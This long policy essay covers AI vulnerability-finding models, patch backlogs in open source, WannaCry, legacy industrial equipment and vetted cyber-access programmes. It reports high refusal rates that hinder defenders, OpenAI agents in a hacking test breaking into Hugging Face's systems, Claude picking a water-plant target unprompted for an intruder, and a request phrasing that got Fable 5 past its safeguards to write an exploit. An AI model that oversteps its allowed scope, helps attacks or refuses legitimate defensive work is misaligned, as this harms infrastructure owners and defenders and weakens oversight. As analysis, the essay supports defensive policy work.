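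The pace of repair improved. Tuskira counted about 16.5 new reports for every credited fix in the project's first weeks, and the ratio between May and November was about 6.6 to 1. But the share of reports that maintainers had acknowledged fell from 91 percent in May to 71 percent in November, which suggests that many maintainers had stopped keeping up with the reports.

The number of reports is also a poor measure of danger. Only 1,862 of the 5,087 had gone through outside triage, and Anthropic warns that the other 3,225 may include false alarms. In October it had put the number of unchecked reports at nearly 5,000. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the totals fell in November because the company removed many duplicates of its other findings and some reports it had withdrawn. Maintainers therefore received more than 21 reports a day, including some duplicates.

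In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of patches. First, most reports were less than 90 days old. Second, some maintainers fix flaws without publishing a security advisory, so Anthropic has to search for these patches with Claude and probably misses some. Third, Anthropic acknowledged that its reports were adding to the work of already overworked maintainers. Several said they were short of time, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly.

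The first reason no longer explains much, because by November every report from the May total was more than five months old. Even if all 629 patches had fixed flaws from the May total, they would cover only 39 percent of those reports, though some of the rest were duplicates or mistakes. The undercount is also unlikely to explain the shortfall. For half of all reports to have led to a patch, Anthropic would have had to miss about three patches for every one it found.

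### What the critics dispute

The lowest count of fixes comes from VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the researcher Patrick Garrity counts 217, about a third of Anthropic's figure for the same date. He uses the public ledger, in which Anthropic lists individual findings. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) breaks down the ledger's 7,349 entries:

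| Status in the ledger | Entries |
|---|---|
| Reported, not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Duplicate | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |
| Fixed | 217 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |

Anthropic reveals the project and the type of flaw only when the disclosure period ends, which can be about 45 days after a patch. The 412 missing fixes are therefore probably among the 4,866 entries the ledger still lists as reported. That would also explain why Garrity found only 15 new fixes between September and November. His own search partly supports the higher figure, because he found 442 entries credited to Anthropic in the CVE system, the standard public catalogue of software flaws.

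Garrity has a better argument about the importance of the findings. The 442 entries are about 0.5 percent of all those published in 2026, and he knows of only two that attackers have exploited. The low number could mean that the flaws were never very useful to attackers, or that maintainers fixed them in time, which was the project's purpose. The count doesn't show which explanation is right, and it leaves out flaws that are still secret.

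He also objects that Anthropic claims 94.2 percent of its reviewed findings are real while marking so many as duplicates. Anthropic's definition allows this because it counts duplicates as real, along with flaws that the maintainer decides not to fix. The percentage is reasonable evidence that the model rarely reports flaws that don't exist, but it does not measure how many separate flaws are worth fixing.

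The model also tends to overstate how serious a flaw is. By May, reviewers had checked 1,752 of the 6,202 findings it rated high or critical. They confirmed 91 percent as real flaws, but only 62 percent as high or critical. If the 62 percent rate holds for all 6,202, almost 3,900 are serious flaws, which is still a large number for volunteers to repair.

The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) was suspicious of the figures. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he called the project "a fantastic PR move" and complained that Anthropic expected people to trust it without seeing the details. Anthropic answers that publishing unpatched flaws would help attackers. As a partial substitute, it publishes a hash, a short code calculated from the text of each report. Anyone can recalculate the code once the report is public and detect whether Anthropic changed the text. But a matching code only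 proves that the report existed earlier, and readers still have to wait to learn whether it was right.

Schneier also denied that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding flaws. The evidence is mixed. Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated attacks. Results from curl, a widely used program for transferring data, look much less impressive.

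Daniel Stenberg, who leads the curl project, describes the first scan in daniel.haxx.se's *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026). The model examined 178,000 lines of code and listed five "confirmed" security flaws. Stenberg's team agreed with one and rated it low in severity. Other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, probably a dozen or more of them for security flaws. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was "primarily marketing", although he thinks AI tools in general find flaws much better than older software did.

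Curl is a hard test because few programs have been checked so many times, and earlier AI tools had already found the easier bugs, so the result doesn't show how Mythos would perform on neglected code. But it suggests that several models can find much of what Mythos finds, in which case withholding Mythos protects less than Anthropic implied in its announcement.

Anthropic has since tried to reduce its own part of the backlog. In October it said it had too few people to validate its findings, and it opened OSS Scanner, a service that scans a project on request and leaves the triage to the maintainers. Curl joined and received 45 reports of security flaws on 5 November. According to the final count in daniel.haxx.se's *curl on OSS-Scanner*, five were security flaws, all of low severity, 36 were ordinary bugs, and three were not bugs. The remaining report mistook correct code for a flaw, and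 its suggested patch would have introduced that flaw.

Stenberg's team had recently raised its standard for calling something a security flaw, which partly explains the low rate. He thought the reports were high quality, and 41 of the 45 identified something to fix. But most of the suggested patches needed more work, and he is considering whether to stay in the programme. If other maintainers have the same experience, the service will find more bugs but take up time they need for serious ones.

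### Owners who repair their own code

Companies that control their own software have done much better. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an older Claude model. Mozilla employs engineers who know the code, and it can send updates directly to users.

Customers of Claude Security, a tool that scans a company's code and proposes fixes, patched more than 2,100 flaws in the tool's first three weeks. That is about 100 a day, roughly 30 times the rate at which open-source maintainers fixed the flaws Anthropic reported to them. Anthropic attributes much of the difference to the companies owning the code they fix. A company can start repairs as soon as it sees a problem, without waiting for an outside firm to check it or a volunteer to read the report.

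The comparison makes the companies look somewhat better than it should. Anthropic doesn't say how many customers there were or how severe the 2,100 flaws were, and a minor fix in one company's program is easier than a change to a library that thousands of other programs use. Even so, these customers were using Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that was already on sale. For their own code, having people to make the repairs seems to have mattered more than having the best model.

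In about the first month, Anthropic's roughly 50 partners also found more than ten thousand flaws that they or the model rated high or critical. Anthropic has not said how many of these the partners have patched, but their updates appear to be growing. One release from Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times the usual number of patches.

### The release and suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic withheld models of this class from the public for nine weeks. On 9 June it released Fable 5 to everyone and gave the less restricted Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners. Eighteen days earlier, it had said that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough for such a release. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the problem in the month before launch.

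Fable 5 has classifiers for hacking like those that block questions about biology. They block clearly harmful requests, such as one for a chain of exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as one to find flaws in a program. Anthropic also set them to block many requests that are probably harmless, so a user who finds a small gap is more likely to reach something harmless than a working attack.

The release replaced limits on access with safeguards on the model's use, and it came before most of the repairs could have taken effect. By Tuskira's estimate, users would have installed the fix for a flaw reported on 7 April sometime between early July and early September. The nine weeks before the release were also shorter than the usual 90-day disclosure period. If the safeguards had failed completely in June, attackers could have used the model against thousands of flaws that defenders knew about but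 had not fixed.

The US government doubted the safeguards almost at once. On 12 June the Department of Commerce imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the order, which required a licence before any foreign person could use either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality immediately, so it cut off access for everyone.

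The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner. They had found a way to phrase requests so that Fable 5 identified several software flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular program and fix its flaws. Anthropic said that the flaws were minor and already known, and that the government had not explained the security concern in detail in its letter.

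Anthropic later tested other models on the examples in the report. Several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same exploit. If the tests were fair, the reported technique added almost no marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already make possible. But the tests don't rule out a more serious gap elsewhere in the safeguards, and the government may have worried that the reported gap would lead to others.

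Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99 percent of the time, but also interrupts ordinary programming more often. On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Lutnick wrote that his department had evaluated the risk of the models reaching the wrong users, but did not give its findings.

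The suspension shows how a broad restriction can also hinder defenders. Glasswing partners lost Mythos 5 along with everyone else, and those outside the first approved group waited more than two weeks to get it back. Partners could still use Anthropic's older models, so patching did not have to stop. The order also came before any demonstrated harm and restricted people who had done nothing wrong, which gave it at least two of the features Kapoor and Narayanan associate with extraordinary intervention. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

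OpenAI faced similar pressure. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the government asked the company to limit its new GPT-5.6 models to a few trusted partners at first. OpenAI complied but said such oversight should not become the long-term default.

Anthropic has since widened access for defenders. It announced in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that Claude Security customers could use the model, and it set up a $35 million fund to secure open-source software. In October it began moving Glasswing members into a broader vetted-access programme for security professionals.

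### When sharing a dangerous tool helps defenders

Security researchers have long argued that telling people about flaws makes software safer. Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe examined when the same is true of sharing other kinds of knowledge. They were responding to a dispute over GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in stages in 2019 because the company feared people would use it to mass-produce fake text. Critics wanted immediate publication and borrowed many of their arguments from the disclosure of software flaws.

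*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) weighs how much publication helps attackers against how much it helps defenders. Publication helps attackers little if they would have made the discovery anyway or lack the skill to use it. It helps defenders if they didn't already know about the problem, enough people will work on it, and an effective solution exists and spreads easily.

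Software flaws usually pass this test. Attackers can often find them independently, programmers can write a patch within weeks, and automatic updates deliver it. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore think disclosure often favours defenders once the software's owner has had time to prepare. They contrast software flaws with a flaw in the master-key systems in many large buildings. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out the master key from an ordinary one, and the only complete fix was to replace the locks in each building with a different system.

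They warned against applying the conclusion about software to AI research, because attacks that use AI often exploit ordinary social habits. Criminals have used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone, and no patch can stop people from recognising one another by voice.

This warning can still apply to Mythos Preview, even though the model attacks software, because sharing a tool that finds thousands of flaws is different from disclosing one flaw. Each patch may still take only two weeks, but the maintainer has 50 reports to deal with. The unmet condition is having enough people to write patches, mainly in volunteer projects. Mozilla meets all the conditions, and open access to the model would probably have helped it as much as Glasswing did.

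Attackers would also need less skill. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that publishing a discovery most helps people who can apply it but could not have made it themselves. A model that both finds a flaw and writes the exploit brings many more people into that group. Mythos Preview did both for wolfSSL, a security library used by billions of devices. Its exploit let an attacker forge the certificates that browsers use to recognise a genuine bank website. The maintainers have fixed the flaw, but an attacker who had the model before then would not have needed to understand the cryptography.

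Their framework therefore supports giving the model to defenders first, which they mention as one possible strategy. It offers less support for ending the restriction after a fixed number of weeks. Defenders benefit from a delay only while they are turning reports into installed patches, and that work had barely begun for many open-source projects by June.

Kapoor and Narayanan are less worried about such tools. In their reply for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that society has already absorbed "superhuman" bug-finding software. Fuzzers run a program on many altered inputs to find ones that crash it. Symbolic execution engines calculate which inputs make a program reach a particular part of its code. Both find flaws on a scale no person could match and have been free to download for years. Defenders gained more from them than attackers did, partly because defenders had better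 access to the systems they were testing.

Curl supports this argument, because it already used older tools well and had little to fear from Mythos Preview. It had used fuzzers for years, and Mythos Preview found no memory-handling flaws, which fuzzers are especially good at exposing. Stenberg also says that AI tools have so far found new examples of familiar kinds of mistakes, but no new kinds.

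The flaw in FFmpeg counts against the argument, since automated tests had run the faulty line millions of times without catching it. OSS-Fuzz, a large fuzzing service for open-source projects, found about 13,000 security flaws in nine years, or about four a day, while outside firms confirmed about 26 of Anthropic's findings a day between May and November, although some were duplicates. A fuzzer also usually only finds a crash, which someone with considerable skill must then turn into an attack. Mythos Preview can often do that step as well, so access to it gives an unskilled attacker more help than a fuzzer would.

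Kapoor and Narayanan concede that earlier transitions were painful, and they think government help with security might have reduced the damage. For a time, 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites and search engines. VulnCheck's count of only two exploited flaws is consistent with a smoother transition this time, but it is also consistent with the restrictions having worked, because attackers have not had open access to Mythos-class models for most of the period.

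Their practical advice fits the evidence from Glasswing better than their historical comparison does. They call the project important but insufficient, and want schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to get AI-assisted security testing and rewards for reporting flaws. These organisations have few people to install patches, and some of their equipment will never get one.

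## WannaCry and industrial equipment: what patching does not reach

On 14 March 2017, Microsoft released a patch for a flaw in the way Windows computers share files. On 12 May, a program called WannaCry began using that flaw to lock computers and demand payment. It affected more than 200,000 machines in at least 100 countries, according to *Investigation* (2017), a report by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog.

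The attack method began as a closely restricted capability. The US National Security Agency (NSA) had found the flaw and reportedly exploited it for years without telling Microsoft. It warned the company after learning that someone had stolen its tool, and in April a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool online. Once the tool was public, a computer's safety depended largely on whether its owner had installed the patch. The American and British governments later blamed North Korea for WannaCry.

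WannaCry was a worm. Each infected computer searched its own network and the internet for others with the same flaw and infected them, without anyone having to open an email. An unpatched machine therefore endangered other unpatched machines, so patching it protected them too, much as vaccinating one person protects others. Organisations with large Windows networks were among the worst hit.

WannaCry badly affected England's National Health Service (NHS), though the NHS was not a specific target. The trusts in the table run NHS hospitals and ambulances.

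| Effect on the NHS in England | Number |
|---|---|
| Trusts disrupted | at least 80 of 236 |
| Trusts infected and locked out of devices | 34 |
| GP practices infected | 595 |
| Appointments recorded as cancelled | 6,912 |
| Estimated total of cancelled appointments | about 19,500 |
| Urgent referrals for possible cancer cancelled | at least 139 |
| Trusts that diverted emergency patients | 5 |

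The other 46 disrupted trusts did not report infections. Some had shut down their systems as a precaution, and others depended on records held by an infected trust. NHS organisations reported no harm to patients. The health department later estimated the cost at £92 million.

Luck limited the damage from WannaCry. The worm tried to contact an unregistered web address and stopped locking files if it got an answer, and a security researcher registered the address that evening. Six weeks later another worm, NotPetya, used the same flaw but had no such off switch. The White House estimated its damage at $10 billion.

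Most of the infected NHS machines ran Windows 7, so their owners could have installed the March patch. The NHS's technology agency had sent alerts about the patch on 17 March and 28 April, but it could not order trusts to install it and had no formal way of checking whether they had. The agency had inspected 88 trusts before the attack, and none had passed. By the Sunday evening after the attack, 44 percent of GP practices had the necessary patches, which suggests that many of them could install the patches quickly once somebody insisted.

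Other machines were harder to fix. About 5 percent of the NHS's computers and medical equipment still ran Windows XP, for which Microsoft had stopped issuing routine patches in 2014. Some MRI scanners had Windows XP built in. The National Audit Office found that hospitals could not update these scanners themselves and often got poor support from the vendors. WannaCry infected 1,220 pieces of diagnostic equipment, and staff disconnected others to protect them. Microsoft released a patch for Windows XP only after the attack had begun.

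### Equipment that outlives its software

The scanners are examples of legacy systems, which are still in use but rarely or never updated. There are many more in factories, power stations and waterworks, which run on programmable logic controllers, small rugged computers that start pumps, open valves and switch circuits. A controller may stay in service for 20 years or more. The FBI said in 2022 that medical devices often remain in use for 10 to 30 years. Microsoft has usually supported each version of Windows for about ten years, so a machine with Windows built in can easily spend half its life without updates.

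Installing a patch often means stopping the process. Refineries may go three to five years between full shutdowns, and a water plant can stop only for as long as its storage lasts. A bad update is also riskier on a controller than on an office computer, because it can damage physical equipment such as a pump. Manufacturers of medical devices and safety equipment also have to show that the changed product is still safe, and in some industries the owner must have the whole installation certified again. If the manufacturer has closed, nobody may still have the source code needed to write a patch.

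The industrial security company Dragos reports in *Launched* (2026), its summary of findings for 2025, that 25 percent of the security advisories it reviewed offered neither a patch nor any other protection. Even so, it considered only 3 percent of the flaws urgent. It thought 71 percent could wait for the next maintenance period or be covered by other measures, and that the rest weren't worth fixing. EmberOT, another security company, reached a similar conclusion in *ICS/OT Vulnerability Intelligence Report Highlights Gap Between Severity Scores and Real-World Exploitation* (2026). It counted 2,203 industrial flaws rated high or critical in 2024 and 2025, and found confirmed evidence that attackers had a working exploit for only 29.

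These low numbers may not last. They come from a period when few people had the expertise to attack a controller, and the flaws that went unexploited are still there. The number of known flaws is also growing. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published 508 industrial advisories in 2025, 20 percent more than the year before.

Some of the worst weaknesses come from a system's design rather than from programming mistakes. Modbus, a communication protocol that industrial controllers have used since 1979, has no way to check who sent a command. A controller that obeys an attacker's Modbus command is working as designed, so fixing the weakness means changing the design or keeping outsiders from reaching the controller.

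The owners of industrial equipment are often small organizations. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, and roughly four in five serve 3,300 people or fewer. Help Net Security's *Coordinated cyberattack hits more than 30 Minnesota water utilities* (2026) quotes the security company Tenable as saying that small utilities typically have no dedicated security staff for their control systems. Some run their plants through consumer remote-access programs such as TeamViewer.

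### What AI has added so far

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how well AI models can attack two simulated networks, one imitating a company's offices and the other an industrial control system. An attack on the industrial network, called Cooling Tower, takes seven steps. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports tests of seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. The models got further with more computing power, with no sign of levelling off in the range tested.

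In April 2026, Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower, though AISI cautioned that this did not necessarily mean the model was bad at industrial attacks. In May, Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reported that a version of the model had completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* says that in February the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend.

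At a success rate of three in ten, five independent attempts would have an 83 percent chance of at least one success, though in a real plant a failed attempt might alert the operators. AISI also says its findings do not show how models would perform against defended company systems. That caveat is less reassuring for a small waterworks, which may have hardly any defences.

In the best-documented real case, AI helped an attacker get close to a plant's controls. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unidentified intruder broke into several Mexican government bodies, including a water utility serving Monterrey. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack, Warns Dragos* says the intruder seemed to have no experience with industrial systems and used Claude for most of the technical work. According to WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI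 to map pathways into water utility OT systems*, Claude identified a system connected to the plant as a valuable target without being told to look for one. The attempt to get into the control system failed. The security firm Dragos found no new industrial attack techniques, but it concluded that AI had made known methods much faster to use.

In a larger campaign that summer, attackers interfered with control equipment at more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota on 26 and 27 July. Scripps News' *FBI investigates as Michigan joins Minnesota in reporting cyberattacks* (2026) also reports attacks on nine systems in Michigan. The FBI received reports from at least seven states, according to FOX 9's *Cyberattack targets 30+ water systems in Minnesota*. Tenable suspects CyberAv3ngers, a group linked to Iran, but The Hacker News' *Coordinated Cyberattack Targets 30+ Minnesota Water Systems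 as One Plant Goes Offline* (2026) reports that officials had not named anyone.

The evidence that AI played a part in those attacks is indirect. In August, five US agencies (the NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA) warned that attackers were using AI-generated scripts, disguised as monitoring tools, against Siemens controllers. Sabin (2026), in *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack*, links this type of device to the attacks on water systems, but the FBI named a different make, Allen-Bradley, in its account of those attacks. The agencies' warning also describes reconnaissance and preparation, not damage.

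Siemens said the warning involved no new flaws. In Smart Industry's *U.S. agencies report cybercriminals used AI-generated code to crack Siemens PLCs*, the company attributes the danger to possible misconfiguration and insecure operation, which a patch would do little to fix.

Attackers have usually lacked knowledge of the plant itself. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) describes a review by the security company Kaspersky of about 40 attacks on industrial firms in the second quarter of 2026, few of which reached the machinery. At an Israeli food producer, an intruder who understood refrigeration destroyed the compressors, and rebuilding the system took most of a week. By contrast, a programming error made malware meant for Israeli water plants delete itself before it could do anything.

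A language model could supply this kind of knowledge, because much of it is in manuals and textbooks. *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) reports tests in which Claude helped develop attacks on controllers that water utilities use. Cyberattacks still rarely cause physical damage. TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes* reports that the security company Waterfall counted 57 cyberattacks with physical effects worldwide in 2025.

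### Substitutes for a patch

Owners who cannot patch a machine can still make it harder to reach or easier to do without. The times below are rough guesses for a small site, and a refinery or hospital would need much longer.

| Measure | Time needed | Main cost | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take equipment off the internet | hours to days | travel to the site, or a secure remote connection | intruders already inside, infected USB sticks |
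| Separate it from office networks | weeks to months | firewalls, rewiring, engineers' time | connections that staff or suppliers still need |
| Monitor its network | months | sensors, and people to read the alerts | everything, until someone responds |
| Prepare to run it by hand | weeks, then regular practice | trained staff | processes too fast or complex for people |
| Replace it | months to years | new equipment and a shutdown | flaws in the new equipment |
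| Rewrite its software in a safer language | years, by the manufacturer | programming and testing | weak passwords and bad settings |

Taking equipment off the internet is the cheapest option and works quickly. In October 2024 the security company Censys found nearly 400 control screens for American water plants reachable online, some without a password. Censys and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) got the owners and the manufacturer to act. Within a few weeks 58 percent of the screens were secure, and by the following May fewer than 6 percent were still open without a password. But a small utility may rely on remote access because one person looks after several sites.

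Separating networks stops an intruder who has broken into an office computer from moving on to the controllers. It would also have protected the NHS's old scanners from WannaCry, although staff might have had to carry results around by hand. USB sticks can carry an attack even into a network with no outside connection, as happened around 2010 with Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges. Carelessness is a more common problem. Dragos found poor separation between office and industrial networks in 81 percent of its assessments, although its clients may not be typical, since they include companies that sought help after an attack.

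Monitoring can reveal an attack before it does damage, but Dragos found adequate monitoring of industrial networks in only 46 percent of its assessments. Dragos sells such monitoring, so it has an interest in the finding. It also says 82 percent of organisations had no clear rule for when an odd reading should lead to a security investigation. A waterworks without security staff may have nobody to read an alert at night.

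WaterWorld's *Multiple Minnesota water utilities investigate coordinated cyberattack* reports that Braham's treatment plant was offline for nearly two hours, but the other towns it describes switched to manual control without losing service. When hackers cut power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers in December 2015, crews drove to the substations and restored it by hand within hours. The Norwegian aluminium company Norsk Hydro also ran parts of its business manually after a ransomware attack in 2019, but the attack still cost it roughly $70 million. Some services, such as MRI scans, have no manual substitute, and crews could not visit every substation at once if a whole country's grid failed.

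CISA and its Australian, British and Canadian counterparts published guidance on 28 July recommending that operators be able to cut essential systems off from other networks and keep them running, by hand if necessary. The guidance is useful only to utilities that have practised this.

Replacing equipment removes the oldest flaws, but slowly. If equipment lasts 20 years and owners replace it at an even rate, only 5 percent is new each year. A small controller may cost hundreds or a few thousand dollars, and the engineering and shutdown needed to replace it often cost more than the device. An MRI scanner can cost over a million dollars, so a hospital is unlikely to scrap a working one because it runs an old version of Windows.

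Manufacturers could also prevent many flaws by using memory-safe languages such as Rust, which block common mistakes in handling memory. Google has mostly done this for new Android code and left the old code alone. Memory errors fell from 76 percent of Android's security flaws in 2019 to below 20 percent in 2025. Google argues that old code needs rewriting less urgently because engineers have already found many of its mistakes. Some mistakes go unfound for decades, however, such as the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw that Mythos Preview found, and neglected industrial code has had far less checking than Android. Even a perfect rewrite would have to be installed, and it would not stop a controller from carrying out commands that anybody can send.

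### Public help and legal duties

Small American utilities depend heavily on CISA, which issues warnings and scans their internet connections for free. The agency shrank from about 3,400 employees to about 2,400 during 2025. In September 2025 it stopped funding the centre that had shared free warnings with state and local governments. A federal programme set up in 2021 offered those governments $1 billion for cybersecurity over four years, but Sabin reports uncertainty about future grants. Giving each of the country's community water systems just $20,000 would cost the same $1 billion, and the grants also had to cover schools, police forces and other local services.

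Federal law has required water systems serving more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including cyberattacks, since 2018. In 2024 the EPA said that over 70 percent of the systems it had inspected since the previous September were violating basic parts of that law. Some had never changed default passwords. In 2023 the EPA had tried to have states check cybersecurity during their regular inspections, but it withdrew the policy that October after states and industry groups sued. Jones (2026) reports in *What we know so far about the hacking campaign* that the summer's attacks have increased support for stricter oversight and more funding.

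The European Union puts more of the burden on manufacturers. Its Cyber Resilience Act covers most products with digital parts. Under the version adopted in 2024, manufacturers must, from 11 September 2026, report flaws that attackers are exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours. From December 2027, they must design new products securely and provide security updates for as long as a product is expected to be in use, normally at least five years. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

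The Act will do little for equipment already installed. The reporting duty applies to older products, but the design and update duties generally don't unless someone substantially modifies those products. Medical devices fall under separate rules. The EU's NIS2 directive gives operators such as water and energy companies their own security duties, although it generally leaves out the smallest. Since 2023, American law has required manufacturers to plan for fixing flaws in new connected medical devices, but not in the older ones, which hospitals will be using for years.

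### When this justifies longer restriction

Waiting to release a model until legacy equipment is safe would take decades. If owners replaced 5 percent of their old equipment a year, at least 95 percent of it would still be in use when open-weight models caught up in 3 to 12 months. A delay of that length would usefully postpone some attacks, but it would leave owners almost as exposed as before.

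The case for delay is stronger when owners can use the time to take equipment off the internet or set up a firewall. Censys and the EPA found exposed screens and got most of them secured within weeks. Six months would be enough to repeat that work on a much larger scale if an agency had the staff to find and call the owners, but without that staff, extending the restriction would gain little.

Restriction also does little against states that already know the equipment. In 2023 CyberAv3ngers broke into at least 75 controllers, mostly through default or missing passwords, and did not need a frontier model to do it. Withholding new models would not have stopped the Monterrey intruder either, who used models already on sale, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1, though closing the intruder's accounts sooner might have helped.

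Restricting access could matter more against people who want to damage a plant but don't know how. If available models still make mistakes about refrigeration or water treatment that a newer model would avoid, withholding the newer one protects every plant that is safe mainly because attackers lack this knowledge. The Cooling Tower results give some reason to think the newest models are better at this, but a seven-step simulation is weak evidence about any particular plant.

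Old controllers, like the master-key locks that Shevlane and Dafoe describe, have no quick fix, so withholding help with them also harms defenders less than withholding a bug-finding tool from Mozilla would. Developers therefore have better grounds for blocking help with attacks on old controllers than for blocking all security work. The line is as hard to draw as it is in biology, because a maintenance engineer and a saboteur may ask the same questions.

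Most attacks on waterworks cause limited harm, because the attacker has to break into each plant separately and local staff can usually restore service. A worm that spread between controllers could disable thousands of plants before anyone could disconnect them, and many would have no patch to install afterwards. Keeping the ability to build such a worm scarce for even a year would be worth considerable inconvenience to legitimate users, provided that utilities spent the year separating their networks and practising manual control.

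## Vetted access to cyber-capable models: which attackers it stops

A developer can limit who has access to a model's attack skills without withholding the whole model. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both offered models to the public with safeguards that refused most offensive security work, and relaxed those refusals for people and organisations they had vetted.

In August, OpenAI divided its programme, Daybreak, into two tiers (*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, 2026). Daybreak Blue is for everyday defence, such as analysing malicious software or checking that a patch works. Daybreak Red is for teams that look for weaknesses by attacking systems with the owner's permission, and it includes models trained for that work.

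Red access allows far more attack work than Blue. OpenAI tested how often its models completed requests for advanced attack work, such as getting past a login or chaining exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol, then the company's leading public model, completed 1.5 percent of requests with its normal safeguards and 2.0 percent with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which requires Red access, completed 95 percent.

OpenAI was stricter with GPT-6 Astra, which it released on 3 September. *Path to Astra* (2026) rates the model "Critical" for hacking, meaning that with the right tools it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. In one test it took over a computer when a hardened browser opened a single file. At first only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work, and OpenAI said Blue members would get this access later. But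 an OpenAI help page, updated after a newer model launched in November, says Astra refuses the same requests from Blue members as from the public unless their organisation also has Red.

OpenAI also tested Astra with attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking. Astra refused 91.5 percent of them, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Since an attacker can keep trying, OpenAI also screens requests with classifiers and looks for misuse across conversations. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as high risk.

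Anthropic had started its own programme by May. Its help page *Cyber Verification Program*, updated on 6 October, describes three tiers, all of which include Mythos models.

| Tier | Who can apply | Main checks | Work it opens up |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | adults, organisations, governments | identity, account security, planned use | everyday defence, with fewer refusals on models such as GPT-6 Sol |
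| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | organisations | the same, plus separate approval for the newest cyber model | advanced testing, developing exploits |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | individuals, organisations | photo ID or business registration, multi-factor login | analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming flaws |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | organisations, up to 75 users | background checks, company devices, proof of earlier testing work | authorised attacks, developing exploits |
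| Anthropic, Specialized Access | organisations, up to 25 users | the same, plus managed devices and a review with the US government | testing power grids, flight systems and bank transfer networks |

Anyone can use Claude to review code, patch known flaws and sort security alerts without approval. Cycode, a security company in Anthropic's programme, says that Claude blocks two kinds of work by default. Approval can unblock the first kind, which has a clear defensive use, such as exploiting a flaw to prove that it is real. The second kind, writing ransomware or stealing data in bulk, stays blocked for everyone. Anthropic also forbids extortion, physical damage and attacks that overload a service, even for its most trusted customers.

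Many of the checks protect an honest customer's account from thieves. OpenAI requires individual members to use hardware security keys, and Anthropic makes Defense customers replace their access keys at least every seven days. The checks on intent are weaker. An individual can apply for Defense Access with a passport and a description of their security work, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. A passport doesn't show what its owner plans to do, but it gives investigators a name if the owner commits a crime. Anthropic also normally keeps customers' data so that it can look for misuse.

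Red Team Access is harder to get by deception. A small testing firm needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. These requirements should keep out most people who merely claim to be professionals, but they are a smaller obstacle for an intelligence service with real companies and engineers. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published how many dangerous applicants it has turned away.

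### Defenders outside the programmes

In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* reported that many defenders were running into high refusal rates on frontier models. OODA Loop's *How AI guardrails are impeding the work of offensive cybersecurity researchers* adds that the limits obstruct researchers who look for flaws by attacking systems. Cisco's security research group, Talos, calls this problem the "safety penalty". Most security teams can't afford to run a comparable model themselves, so they may have no good substitute when a rented one refuses.

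Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, ran into this problem in July 2026, after OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into its systems. *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, an opinion letter published by DeepLearning.AI, says that safeguards on other closed models hindered the defence and that an open-weight model helped in the end. The letter argues for open models, but Hugging Face had an obvious need for help, and even a two-day review is too slow during an attack. Vetting customers would not have prevented this attack, because it began in OpenAI's own test.

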